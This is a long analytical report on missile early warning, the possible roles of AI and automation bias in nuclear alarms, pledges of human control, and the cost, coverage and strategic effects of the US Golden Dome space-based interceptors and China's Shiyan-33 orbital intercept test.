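The United States now relies mainly on about ten satellites in high orbits to detect missile launches. A handful of them can cover almost the whole Earth from 36,000 km up, but each one is hard to replace. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017. The risk of attack is one reason the United States is adding many smaller satellites in low orbit.

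A satellite 1,000 km up is about 36 times closer to a missile than one in high orbit, so it receives roughly 1,300 times as much of the missile's heat. It can follow dimmer objects, such as a gliding hypersonic weapon, but it covers a much smaller area, so many are needed. The Space Development Agency, a branch of the Space Force, is buying them in batches called tranches. The first operational tranche includes 28 tracking satellites. The second includes 54, according to Oxford's *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures* (2026). The third adds 72, with launches from 2029. In 2026 the agency ordered another 36, according to Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* (2026). These orders total about 190 tracking satellites, and relay satellites bring the whole network well into the hundreds.

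Few of these satellites are in orbit yet. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* reports that a launch on 10 October 2026 brought the first operational batch to 84 satellites in orbit. Each of the four launches carried 21 satellites, the size of a group of relay satellites, so the batch's tracking satellites were apparently still on the ground. The agency expects the first military use in 2027. Jewett's (2026) *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* reports that testing in orbit began slowly but had sped up by August.

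The older satellites were certified for nuclear use, a process that tests whether they might introduce errors into the chain of command. Hays warns that the new networks are arriving faster than officials can decide how to certify them. An alert from an old satellite might be enough to wake the president, but nobody has said publicly how much to trust an alert from a cheaper, uncertified one. Some of the new satellites will also be precise enough to guide interceptors, which gives a rival a reason to count them as part of a missile defence.

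Russia replaced Oko with the Tundra satellites and had launched six of a planned ten by the end of 2022. Outside analysts doubt that all six still work. For part of 2015, between the two systems, Russia had no warning satellites and depended on its ground radars. Ukraine attacked one of those radars, at Armavir, with drones in May 2024. China began using warning satellites much later than Russia. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which would make it possible to launch on warning. Neither government has published false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often their crews have to judge whether a warning is false, as Petrov did.

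### What AI does now and what is only proposed

Warning systems have used automation since the 1950s, but the early programs followed rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning from examples is at a much earlier stage. The table separates existing work from proposals and mainly follows Hays.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Recognising a rocket plume by its infrared pattern | In service since the 1970s, without machine learning |
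| Telling launches from sunlight or space debris | The Space Force is exploring AI |
| Following missiles against a cluttered background | The Missile Defense Agency has run AI experiments |
| Linking American and allied sensors into one automatically managed network | Proposed |
| Predicting an attack before any launch | Proposed |
| Simulating a rival's next move during a crisis | Proposed |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published in September 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He thought AI was all but certain to enter neighbouring systems (Shanahan, 2025). US Strategic Command told Congress the same year that it would use AI to speed up human decisions, but the United States has announced no policy of using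 it at the critical points, and Russia and China have disclosed even less.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

A program can learn what a rocket launch looks like from real examples. Hundreds of space rockets take off every year, armies test missiles, and the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran have added many attacks with shorter-range missiles. Sensors also record many ordinary clouds, fires and reflections. But no state has ever fired an intercontinental missile at another, so the program has to learn what a large nuclear attack looks like from simulations.

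A learning system trained on simulated attacks could fail in conditions the simulation's designers did not anticipate. The engineers who designed Oko chose its orbits to avoid reflected sunlight, yet they did not foresee the alignment that caused its 1983 false alarm. A rival could also deliberately cause errors by imitating a launch or tampering with the training data. Training data from older satellites may not help much for low-orbit sensors, because the background looks different from low orbit and moves quickly beneath the sensor.

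The same shortage affects testing. Under a standard statistical rule, testers need about 300,000 checks without an error to be 95 per cent sure that errors occur less than once in 100,000 checks. If the system checks its sensors every ten minutes, that takes nearly six years, and the count starts again after every major software update. To show with the same confidence that the system detects at least 99.9 per cent of attacks, testers would need it to detect about 3,000 in a row. Only simulated attacks can supply that number, so the result depends on how realistic the simulations are.

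### What an alarm means

As in the searches for launchers and submarines, most alarms can be false even when the system is very accurate, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

chance of a real attack = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior is the probability, estimated before any alarm sounds, that an attack is under way at a given check. Suppose the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 checks. If the prior is one in a million, a million checks produce on average one real attack, which the system almost certainly detects, and ten false alarms, so about 9 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis has raised the prior to one in a thousand, a million checks produce on average 1,000 attacks and still about ten false alarms, so about 99 per cent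 of alarms are real.

Even the first prior, a one-in-a-million chance of attack at each check, is too high for calm times. With a check every ten minutes, it implies about a 5 per cent chance of attack per year. If the true yearly chance is one in a thousand, only about 0.2 per cent of alarms would come from real attacks.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the false-alarm rate. In each case the system still detects 99.9 per cent of attacks.

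| Prior | One false alarm per 1,000 checks | Per 100,000 | Per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| One in a thousand | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

Raising the detection rate would hardly change these figures, so AI would help mainly by cutting false alarms. But false alarms may become more common in a crisis, when rivals move missiles, jam signals and attack computer networks, and the software meets conditions absent from its training data. If the false-alarm rate rose a hundredfold as the prior probability of an attack rose to one in a thousand, only half of alarms would be real, but officers who still trusted the peacetime false-alarm rate would be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real.

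A second sensor with independent errors helps here as much as in the submarine search. If a radar with the same accuracy confirms the satellite's alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 per cent to 99.99 per cent, even with a prior of one in a million. But if one AI program processes both streams of data, and whatever misleads it about the satellite data also misleads it about the radar data one time in ten, the chance is only 50 per cent. Two sensors feeding one flawed program may therefore give far less protection than the rule about two physical principles is meant to provide.

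Petrov also considered whether a real attack would look like the one his computers reported, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the prior probability of an attack that night was one in a thousand, only one real attack in a thousand would begin with five missiles, and a false alarm could easily show that number. The chance of a real attack then drops from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. His reasoning would be less reassuring today, because a strike on command centres might use only a few missiles.

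### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

The best-known experiments on automation bias come from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, whose work Horowitz cites. In 1999 they had student volunteers follow a target while watching a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Half of the volunteers also had a computer aid that announced most of the events needing a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not.

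When the aid missed an event, volunteers who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, volunteers followed it about 65 per cent of the time. In missile warning, the first kind of mistake would mean ignoring an attack that the software had missed, and the second would mean confirming a false alarm.

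Training alone may not prevent this. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues showed professional airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other instruments read normal. Every pilot who reached that event shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer who falsely remembers a second sensor agreeing would unknowingly undermine the two-sensor rule. In a follow-up study in 2000, students made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy.

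Unlike these volunteers, warning officers work in teams, train for false alarms, and know the consequences of a mistake. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with AI help, and found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while the best informed did so less. This finding is encouraging for well-trained crews but less so for presidents, who would see the software's output for a few minutes with little idea of how it was produced.

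Accidents give mixed evidence on whether people trust machines too much, because people under pressure can also reject correct information from them. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq misidentified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three airmen, in part because crews trusted the system. Horowitz also cites the 2009 Air France crash as a case of pilots trusting the autopilot, but the autopilot had switched itself off, and the crew failed to respond to a correct stall warning. Hays uses the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to show the danger of automated speed, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending.

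### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

In a 2026 article, Horowitz links both of these errors to the cycle of hype and trust gaps described in the first section. Automation bias is strongest during the hype, when a military may hand warning tasks to software that is not ready. Accidents and disappointments then create a trust gap. Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals still preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had become reliable. In missile warning, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm.

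Experience eventually brings calibration, when people's expectations match what the system can do. Horowitz does not expect every organisation to move through the stages neatly, and suggests that a little distrust of a good algorithm may be useful in missile warning to guard against automation bias. Calibration also needs feedback. Doctors and pilots can compare a program's advice with thousands of outcomes, but warning crews learn only about false alarms unless a real attack occurs, so they might remain at the first or second stage without knowing it.

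Horowitz argues that how much risk a state takes with AI depends on its confidence in its second strike. A state that expects its weapons to survive can keep slow, familiar procedures, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes may accept faster and less reliable automation. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that may be tempted to do this.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, a Cold War precedent, was a response to the fear of losing the leadership in a first strike. According to most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about whether it ever became fully operational.

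Russia today is harder for the theory to explain. It has shown interest in nuclear-armed underwater drones and uncrewed bombers, although its large stockpile should make it very confident that it can retaliate. Horowitz attributes this interest to a different cause, Russia's weaker conventional forces. He also argues that authoritarian leaders may like automation because they distrust their own officers. North Korea and Russia are both authoritarian and both have reason to fear American forces, so their behaviour cannot show which of the two explanations is right.

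If he is correct, though, the searches for launchers and submarines described in earlier sections have a second drawback. An American radar constellation could make a rival less confident that its missiles would survive, and the rival might respond by automating its missile warning. The United States would then face a greater risk of a mistaken launch, even if the radars could not have found most of the missiles.

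### The case that better warning buys time

Horowitz also presents the opposing argument that militaries and leaders have strong reasons not to automate warning carelessly, because militaries want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them. Tired or frightened people also make mistakes. Software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to ask whether the alarm makes sense. Hays agrees that clearer data could allow longer conferences with more people, but recommends that designers put resilience before speed.

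In the earlier 30-minute example, satellites detected the launch after one minute, so faster recognition by AI could save only seconds. Confirmation takes longer because the missile has to rise above the radar's horizon, and software cannot shorten that wait. If AI cut two minutes from the analysis and briefing, the president would have 15 minutes after confirmation instead of 13. The extra time would be useful, but commanders could use it up by delaying the first call or planning for a faster launch.

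Reducing false alarms would help more. In the Bayes example, cutting them a hundredfold raised the probability that a peacetime alarm was real from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. Low-orbit satellites might also track a missile after its engine stops and before radar can detect it. However, they would still be infrared sensors, like the high-orbit satellites, so agreement between the two would not fully replace confirmation by radar.

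Leaders can also make warning less urgent without software. The United States does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after the attack had ended. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait for the detonations, so a false alarm could not trigger a launch. Only states with a secure second strike have this option, and Horowitz expects those states to be careful anyway.

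### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did not mention AI in the text. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. By mid-2025 just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made an explicit promise of this kind, according to SIPRI.

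A broader American declaration on military AI, endorsed by about 60 countries, contained a similar sentence in draft, but Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine countries that voted against it, but China was not.

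The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi nonetheless agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes only Bessent's account and a more general line from China's state news agency about keeping AI under human control.

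At a meeting in early December, 75 states that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for full human control over them and warned about AI in command systems, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

The promises by nuclear-armed states mainly concern who decides to launch. They do not limit the software that filters infrared data, rates an alarm as reliable or summarises a rival's troop movements. A president could keep every promise and still launch because of a false alarm from an AI system. The word "informing" in the 2022 text comes closest to covering warning data, but a state could arguably meet that requirement by having an officer read the software's assessment aloud on a conference call.

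Shanahan worries most about these indirect routes because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are seeing. In the Bayes example, if an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly persuaded leaders to raise the prior from one in a million to one in a thousand, they would judge the same satellite alarm 99 per cent likely to be real instead of 9 per cent, even if the warning system contained no AI. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

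A promise covering warning data would need to be more specific. States could promise, for example, to keep one of their two confirming sensors free of machine learning, with its own crew and its own line to the commander. A rival could not verify this from outside, because satellites cannot detect software and inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret computers. But keeping the promise would benefit the state even if nobody believed it, since it would have a separate source to check when the software raised an alarm.

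## Golden Dome and China's orbital interceptor test

Some of the new American tracking satellites will be precise enough to guide interceptors, and the United States also wants to put interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered work on them in January 2025, as part of a missile defence now called Golden Dome. In October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile in flight. Neither country can yet defend itself with orbital interceptors, and a full attack by a large nuclear power would overwhelm any system now planned. But the survival model showed that even a weak defence can threaten a retaliation already reduced by a first strike.

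### Stopping the last few missiles

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office described one possible system whose orbital layer could engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, firing two interceptors at each. If each interceptor hit 70 per cent of the time, a generous guess for a weapon that no country has shown to work, both would miss 9 per cent of the time, and the layer would stop about nine of the ten missiles. Against 100 missiles launched together, it would stop about nine and let about 91 through. If a first strike had already destroyed 90 of the 100, the layer would let through about one of the remaining ten, and there would be a 39 per cent chance that none arrived.

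Some leaders might find that 39 per cent chance of stopping every warhead tempting in a crisis, but it leaves a 61 per cent chance of at least one nuclear explosion. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people.

Destroying 90 missiles out of 100 would be hard. In the survival model, an attacker that finds all 100 and fires one warhead at each still leaves 20, and 11 of those would get past CBO's layer. To leave only ten, it would have to find 94 of the 100 and fire two warheads at each, which raises the chance of destroying a missile from 80 to 96 per cent. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China has 460 intercontinental missiles. An attacker would have to destroy about 98 per cent of those to leave ten, and it would still have to deal with China's missile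 submarines.

The timing of the retaliation also matters, because satellites that have fired move on and others with full loads replace them. According to the Physical Society, this takes about 200 seconds. Ten missiles launched within a minute can exhaust the interceptors overhead, but if crews launch them four minutes apart, each one meets a fresh set. So an attacker that cut the links between a rival's leaders and its crews would make the surviving missiles easier to stop, because the crews would struggle to launch together. Crews could avoid this by firing at times fixed in advance, but their leaders would have to trust them to fire when no order arrived.

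### The first minutes of flight

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and its final fall through the atmosphere takes less than a minute. The interceptors in Alaska and California that now protect the American mainland attack the warhead while it coasts. Decoys are a serious problem in space because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum.

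A boost-phase interceptor avoids most of this because its target is a large rocket with a bright exhaust that usually has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the interceptor has to hit the missile's body, which is dim beside the exhaust, while the missile is travelling at about 6 km a second, accelerating and perhaps swerving. A hit may also leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and explodes somewhere else, such as Canada.

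The main difficulty is how briefly a missile burns. The Physical Society's panel examined two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. Russian missiles can leave even less time. *The "Golden Dome"*, a physicists' conference talk from 2026, gives 150 seconds as the burn needed to reach Seattle from the nearest Russian missile base. No interceptor launched from a ship or ground base could get deep into Russia or China that quickly, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit overhead already.

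### How many satellites it takes

The panel assumed that satellites could detect a Hwasong-15 45 seconds after launch and that computers could work out its path in another 20. The interceptor then has 220 seconds to reach it. If it accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km a second, it covers about 82 km while speeding up and another 717 km afterwards, or 800 km in all. (The panel's fuller model gives about 1,000 km.) A circle of that radius covers 2 million square kilometres, and the Earth's surface is 510 million, so

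satellites needed = Earth's surface ÷ (π × reach²) = about 250

This number of satellites would keep one within reach of any given point if their circles of coverage fitted together perfectly. They do not, because the satellites are always moving. At about 7.7 km a second, each one crosses the circle around a launch site in three and a half minutes and then spends most of its orbit out of reach. Averaged over the whole Earth, a satellite is within reach of a particular launch site about 0.4 per cent of the time. Real constellations need extra satellites to cover the gaps, so the panel's figures are higher than this simple count.

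| Missile and time allowed for a human decision | Reach | Simple count | Panel, one missile | Panel, ten missiles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, none | 800 km | 250 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15, 30 seconds | 680 km | 350 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18, none | 400 km | 1,020 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18, 30 seconds | 280 km | 2,100 | 3,600 | 36,000 |

The simple count is always too low, but it rises in almost the same proportions as the panel's estimates. Halving an interceptor's reach quadruples the number of satellites needed. Each missile in a salvo needs its own interceptors overhead, so stopping ten missiles takes about ten times as many satellites as stopping one.

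The choice of orbits determines which countries the system threatens. The panel assumed orbits that stay within 45 degrees of the equator, which would cover North Korea and much of China but miss Russia's present launch sites. Orbits that pass near the poles cover every country. Other countries can track the satellites and see which orbits Washington has chosen.

### Comparing the estimates

CBO's system has 7,800 interceptor satellites, a number between the panel's figures for ten slow missiles and ten fast ones. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome could require 7,800 space interceptors* describes them as flying in nearly polar orbits, 300 to 500 km up. Atmospheric drag at that height brings satellites down within about five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the United States would have to keep replacing the whole fleet.

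CBO put the cost of the whole national missile defence at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the orbital layer accounts for 60 per cent of this, or about $720 billion. If the fleet has to be bought four times in 20 years, each satellite costs about $23 million. The Physical Society's panel estimated $100 billion to $180 billion for a first set of 5,500 satellites, or $18 million to $33 million each. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the price of a satellite, and their totals differ mainly because they assume different fleet sizes and replacement rates.

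Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at the think tank CSIS, objected in the Inquirer that CBO had to assume the number and types of interceptors. He said no air defence protects a whole country all the time, so a real system might aim for less. The panel's work partly supports this. Matching orbits to the latitude of the launch sites might cut the number of satellites by up to half, although the missiles' different targets would make the reduction smaller. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute puts the cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, and interceptors account for most of the spread, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

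The highest published totals come from critics. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites $3.6 trillion for an expansive system and ratios as high as 1,600 interceptors for each attacking missile. That ratio matches the panel's figure for one fast-burning missile and no decision time, so it is a reasonable estimate for a hard case but not for the average one.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion through 2035. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers outside groups take the price of an old system and multiply it. This objection is weaker against the unit price, since a new design would have to be many times cheaper to close the gap. The totals also differ because CBO's $1.2 trillion covers 20 years of a system that meets all of Trump's order, while Guetlein's plan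 covers a shorter period and starts mostly with equipment the military already owns.

### Where software has to decide

In the first minute after a launch, sensors on several satellites have to detect the same plume, combine their data into one track and pass it on as they move out of view. Software then has to estimate the type of missile, which determines how many seconds of burn remain. Training the software on the many test launches that militaries have recorded should help, but less so if a rival has hidden a faster-burning missile or launches cheap rockets as decoys.

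Assigning the interceptors is the easiest task for a computer, though it looks the hardest. There are about 2.4 quadrillion ways to assign twenty interceptors to ten missiles, two to each, but ordinary optimisation software can find the best one in a fraction of a second without machine learning, provided that the tracks are accurate.

The decision to fire is harder to automate safely, but leaving it to a person is expensive. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision when defending against ten Hwasong-18s takes 20,000 more interceptors. At CBO's implied price of $23 million each, these would cost about $460 billion every time the fleet is replaced, which gives a government short of money a strong reason to remove the person from the decision. Even with 30 seconds, a person could do little more than approve what the software recommends, and automation bias does the most harm in that situation.

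In practice, the human decision would probably come earlier, when a commander switched the system to automatic. From then on, software would have to distinguish an attack from a missile test, a satellite launch or a deception. A mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but in a crisis, a country that lost a rocket over its own territory to an American satellite could reasonably believe that war had started.

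The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not mention interceptors. The broader understanding that Bessent described in November might apply to a system that leaves humans no time to decide, but neither government has said that it does.

The Space Force wanted to demonstrate Golden Dome's overall design by the end of 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, and early trials test whether sensor data reaches the interceptors. Officials have not disclosed how much of the command software learns from examples or whether a person will have to approve each shot. A rival has to assume that the system will fire quickly and cannot know how often it will be wrong.

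### Money, prototypes and tests

Trump signed the Golden Dome order on 27 January 2025, a week after taking office, under the name "Iron Dome for America". *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that the order called for, at a minimum, "proliferated" space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase. The idea dates from the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative led to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for a large fleet of small interceptors with their own sensors and computers. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

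The Space Force awarded its first contracts for the new interceptors in November 2025, and by April 2026 it had committed up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, including SpaceX, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The companies are competing for prizes in four stages. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* (2026) reports that all 12 had passed the first stage, a design and tests of components, by August. They now have to build hardware that can go into space, show that it works there, and then show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome.

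ExecutiveGov gives 2027 as the date for the first prototype flights, but Reuters reports that the Space Force is aiming for an initial test in 2028. The final test, in which an interceptor must find and destroy a missile, is due in 2029, and the military could start buying working systems in 2030.

The United States may never buy space-based interceptors for Golden Dome. Guetlein told a House subcommittee in April that the technology exists, but that nobody knows whether the country can build it affordably and at scale, and that production will not go ahead if it can't, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Congress had approved about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by then. In August, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's plea for funding.

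The plan for the next two years is much smaller than what the order called for. On 17 September, Guetlein said the first phase, due by 2028, would deter a "decapitation" strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. This phase will mostly upgrade and connect existing systems. A second phase, due by 2035, will use technology that is not ready yet.

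### The Shiyan-33 test

China launched Shiyan-33 from the Jiuquan launch centre on 27 March 2026. CASC, the satellite's state-owned manufacturer, said only that it was a test satellite and had reached its planned orbit (*China successfully launches new test satellite*, 2026). State media said its purpose was to conduct experiments on the space environment.

Reuters reported on 1 December, citing four people familiar with the matter, that China had tested a weapon in low orbit in late October, and the Pentagon confirmed that it knew of a test (carried in The Straits Times as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*). Two people also confirmed the test to ABC News. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that China had launched a missile from the ground and that Shiyan-33, a satellite about the size of a large car, had fired a projectile at it in flight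 (carried in The Straits Times as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*). No country was previously known to have tried this.

Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit, where the missile took off or where it came down. Business Today's *Beijing's new milestone* says that independent analysts link the test to a launch from Taiyuan on 31 October. That launch would fit the satellite's path, but the link remains a guess. Two of Reuters' sources said that the test left no dangerous debris. A hit is still possible, because a missile below orbital speed falls back to Earth, and much of the wreckage could fall with it.

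At a defence forum in California on 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, called the test brazen and said China had tried to hide it by firing a surface-to-air missile at the same time, according to Reuters' *China’s ‘brazen’ weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said beside him that the United States had tested space weapons too. Republic World's *China Tests Space-Based Weapon To Intercept Ground-Launched Missile* reports that Meink said America and its allies had held back for years to discourage others, but that at some point it becomes "irresponsible" not to act. Trump had already told reporters on 1 December that the United States was testing many things in space and was well ahead.

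The test shows that China can build a manoeuvrable satellite that carries a projectile, and can bring it together with a target missile at a chosen moment. This is much less useful for defence, because China controlled both launches and could wait until the satellite was in the right place. An enemy firing in retaliation would choose when to launch, and the geometry described above means that a single satellite would almost always be out of position. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that covering any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

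Even a Chinese constellation as large as the one that CBO priced would do little to weaken the American second strike. One Ohio-class submarine carries about 20 missiles, twice the salvo such a constellation could handle, and can fire them within minutes from any of a vast number of places in the ocean. Two of Reuters' sources said that American officials also saw the weapon as a threat to American satellites, which is the more realistic worry for now.

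### Objections from Beijing and Moscow, and the American reply

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. They accused Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, meaning that one side's defences affect how many missiles the other needs. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the project had a strongly offensive character and urged the United States to drop it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for Washington and hoping it would lead to new arms-control talks.

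Trump's order gives the objection some support because it calls for both interceptors and ways of defeating missiles before launch. A Chinese planner therefore does not have to infer this combination from separate programmes.

China tested ground-based interceptors in 2010, 2013, 2014, 2018, 2021 and 2022, according to The Washington Times' *China conducts new missile defense test*, while objecting that an American battery in South Korea undermined its deterrent. On 30 October 2026, within days of the Shiyan-33 test, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposed placing weapons in space. This record will make it harder for Beijing to ask for a ban, though it doesn't reduce the effect of an American defence on Chinese forces.

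The United States replies that Golden Dome protects its ability to retaliate. One of the order's aims is to "guarantee" a secure second strike, and the first phase is meant to stop an enemy from killing the people who would order it. The idea is sound, because American submarines are very hard to find and an attacker would do better to aim at the leaders and communications links that control them. A defence that made a quick strike on Washington unlikely to succeed would reduce a president's need to fire on warning. Kent and Thaler thought in 1990 that a small defence might do no harm.

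But protecting leaders does not require thousands of satellites. Ground-based interceptors near the capital and the main command posts would be enough, and they could not protect New York or Chicago from retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on much the same distinction. It banned nationwide and space-based missile defences but let each side defend its capital or a missile field. The United States left the treaty in 2002. If the American government wanted to convince Moscow and Beijing that it was only protecting its second strike, it could build only the first phase, but its order calls for much more.

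Some American specialists think existing US defences are too weak to worry anyone. The Atlantic Council argues that they date from more than 20 years ago and were never meant to stop Chinese or Russian missiles. That is true of the current defences, and CBO found that a full attack by a large power would overwhelm even the far more capable system it studied. CBO also judged the strategic consequences of such a system unclear, because they "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability". The Physical Society's panel points out that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start to react as soon as work on it begins. China's and Russia's new missiles, covered in a later section, are partly such a reaction.

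### Could cheap interceptors make a disarming strike possible?

Pimpale warns that a large lead in AI could undo deterrence, and missile defence is one way this could happen. AI systems would design interceptors and run the factories and launch sites, lowering prices until a country could afford a huge constellation. That country could then destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest from orbit.

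The usual answer has been that the defence would cost far more than the missiles it had to stop. The Physical Society's panel estimated that an extra intercontinental missile costs about $20 million and that the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. CBO's figures imply a similar ratio, since 780 satellites for each missile, at $23 million apiece, would cost about $18 billion.

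That ratio is not fixed. The panel notes that SpaceX planned to build and launch 12,000 Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a tonne. The panel expected an interceptor to weigh about 400 kg, with another 200 kg for the platform that keeps it powered and in contact. At Starlink's price, each interceptor and its platform would cost $1.8 million, and CBO's whole fleet would cost $14 billion instead of about $180 billion. Interceptors are harder to build than communications satellites, and the panel knew of no American military programme that had achieved such savings. Still, a tenfold fall in price is conceivable, with or without AI.

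The defence would still spend about $1.4 billion to match a $20 million missile, or 70 times as much. For the two sides to spend the same, each satellite would have to cost about $26,000, including launch. Launching a 600 kg satellite on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket costs about $840,000, so the defence could not meet that price even if AI made the satellites for nothing. Launch costs would fall low enough, to $12,000, only at the $20 per kilogram that Elon Musk has promised for the larger Starship.

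This comparison assumes that nobody strikes first. If an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of a rival's missiles on the ground, the rival has to buy ten for each additional one that survives, on average. The attacker's missile defence then costs seven times as much as the rival's extra missiles, and only about 1.4 times as much if the first strike destroys 98 per cent. Including the price of silos, launchers and crews would favour the attacker further. The old cost argument therefore holds only while a state's missiles are hard to find and destroy, and AI is more likely to undermine it by improving the search for missiles than by making satellites cheaper.

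Cheap satellites would still reduce the share of China's missiles that a first strike has to destroy. CBO's layer can engage ten missiles at once, so an attacker relying on it would first have to destroy 98 per cent of China's 460 missiles. A layer with ten times as many satellites could engage 100 at once, and the first strike would need to destroy only 78 per cent. Those 78,000 satellites would cost about $140 billion at $1.8 million each, and the same again every five years. Nine of the 100 missiles would still get through, with more than nine warheads if some missiles carry several. Firing four interceptors at each missile would cut the number of missiles that get through to about one, but would require twice as many satellites.

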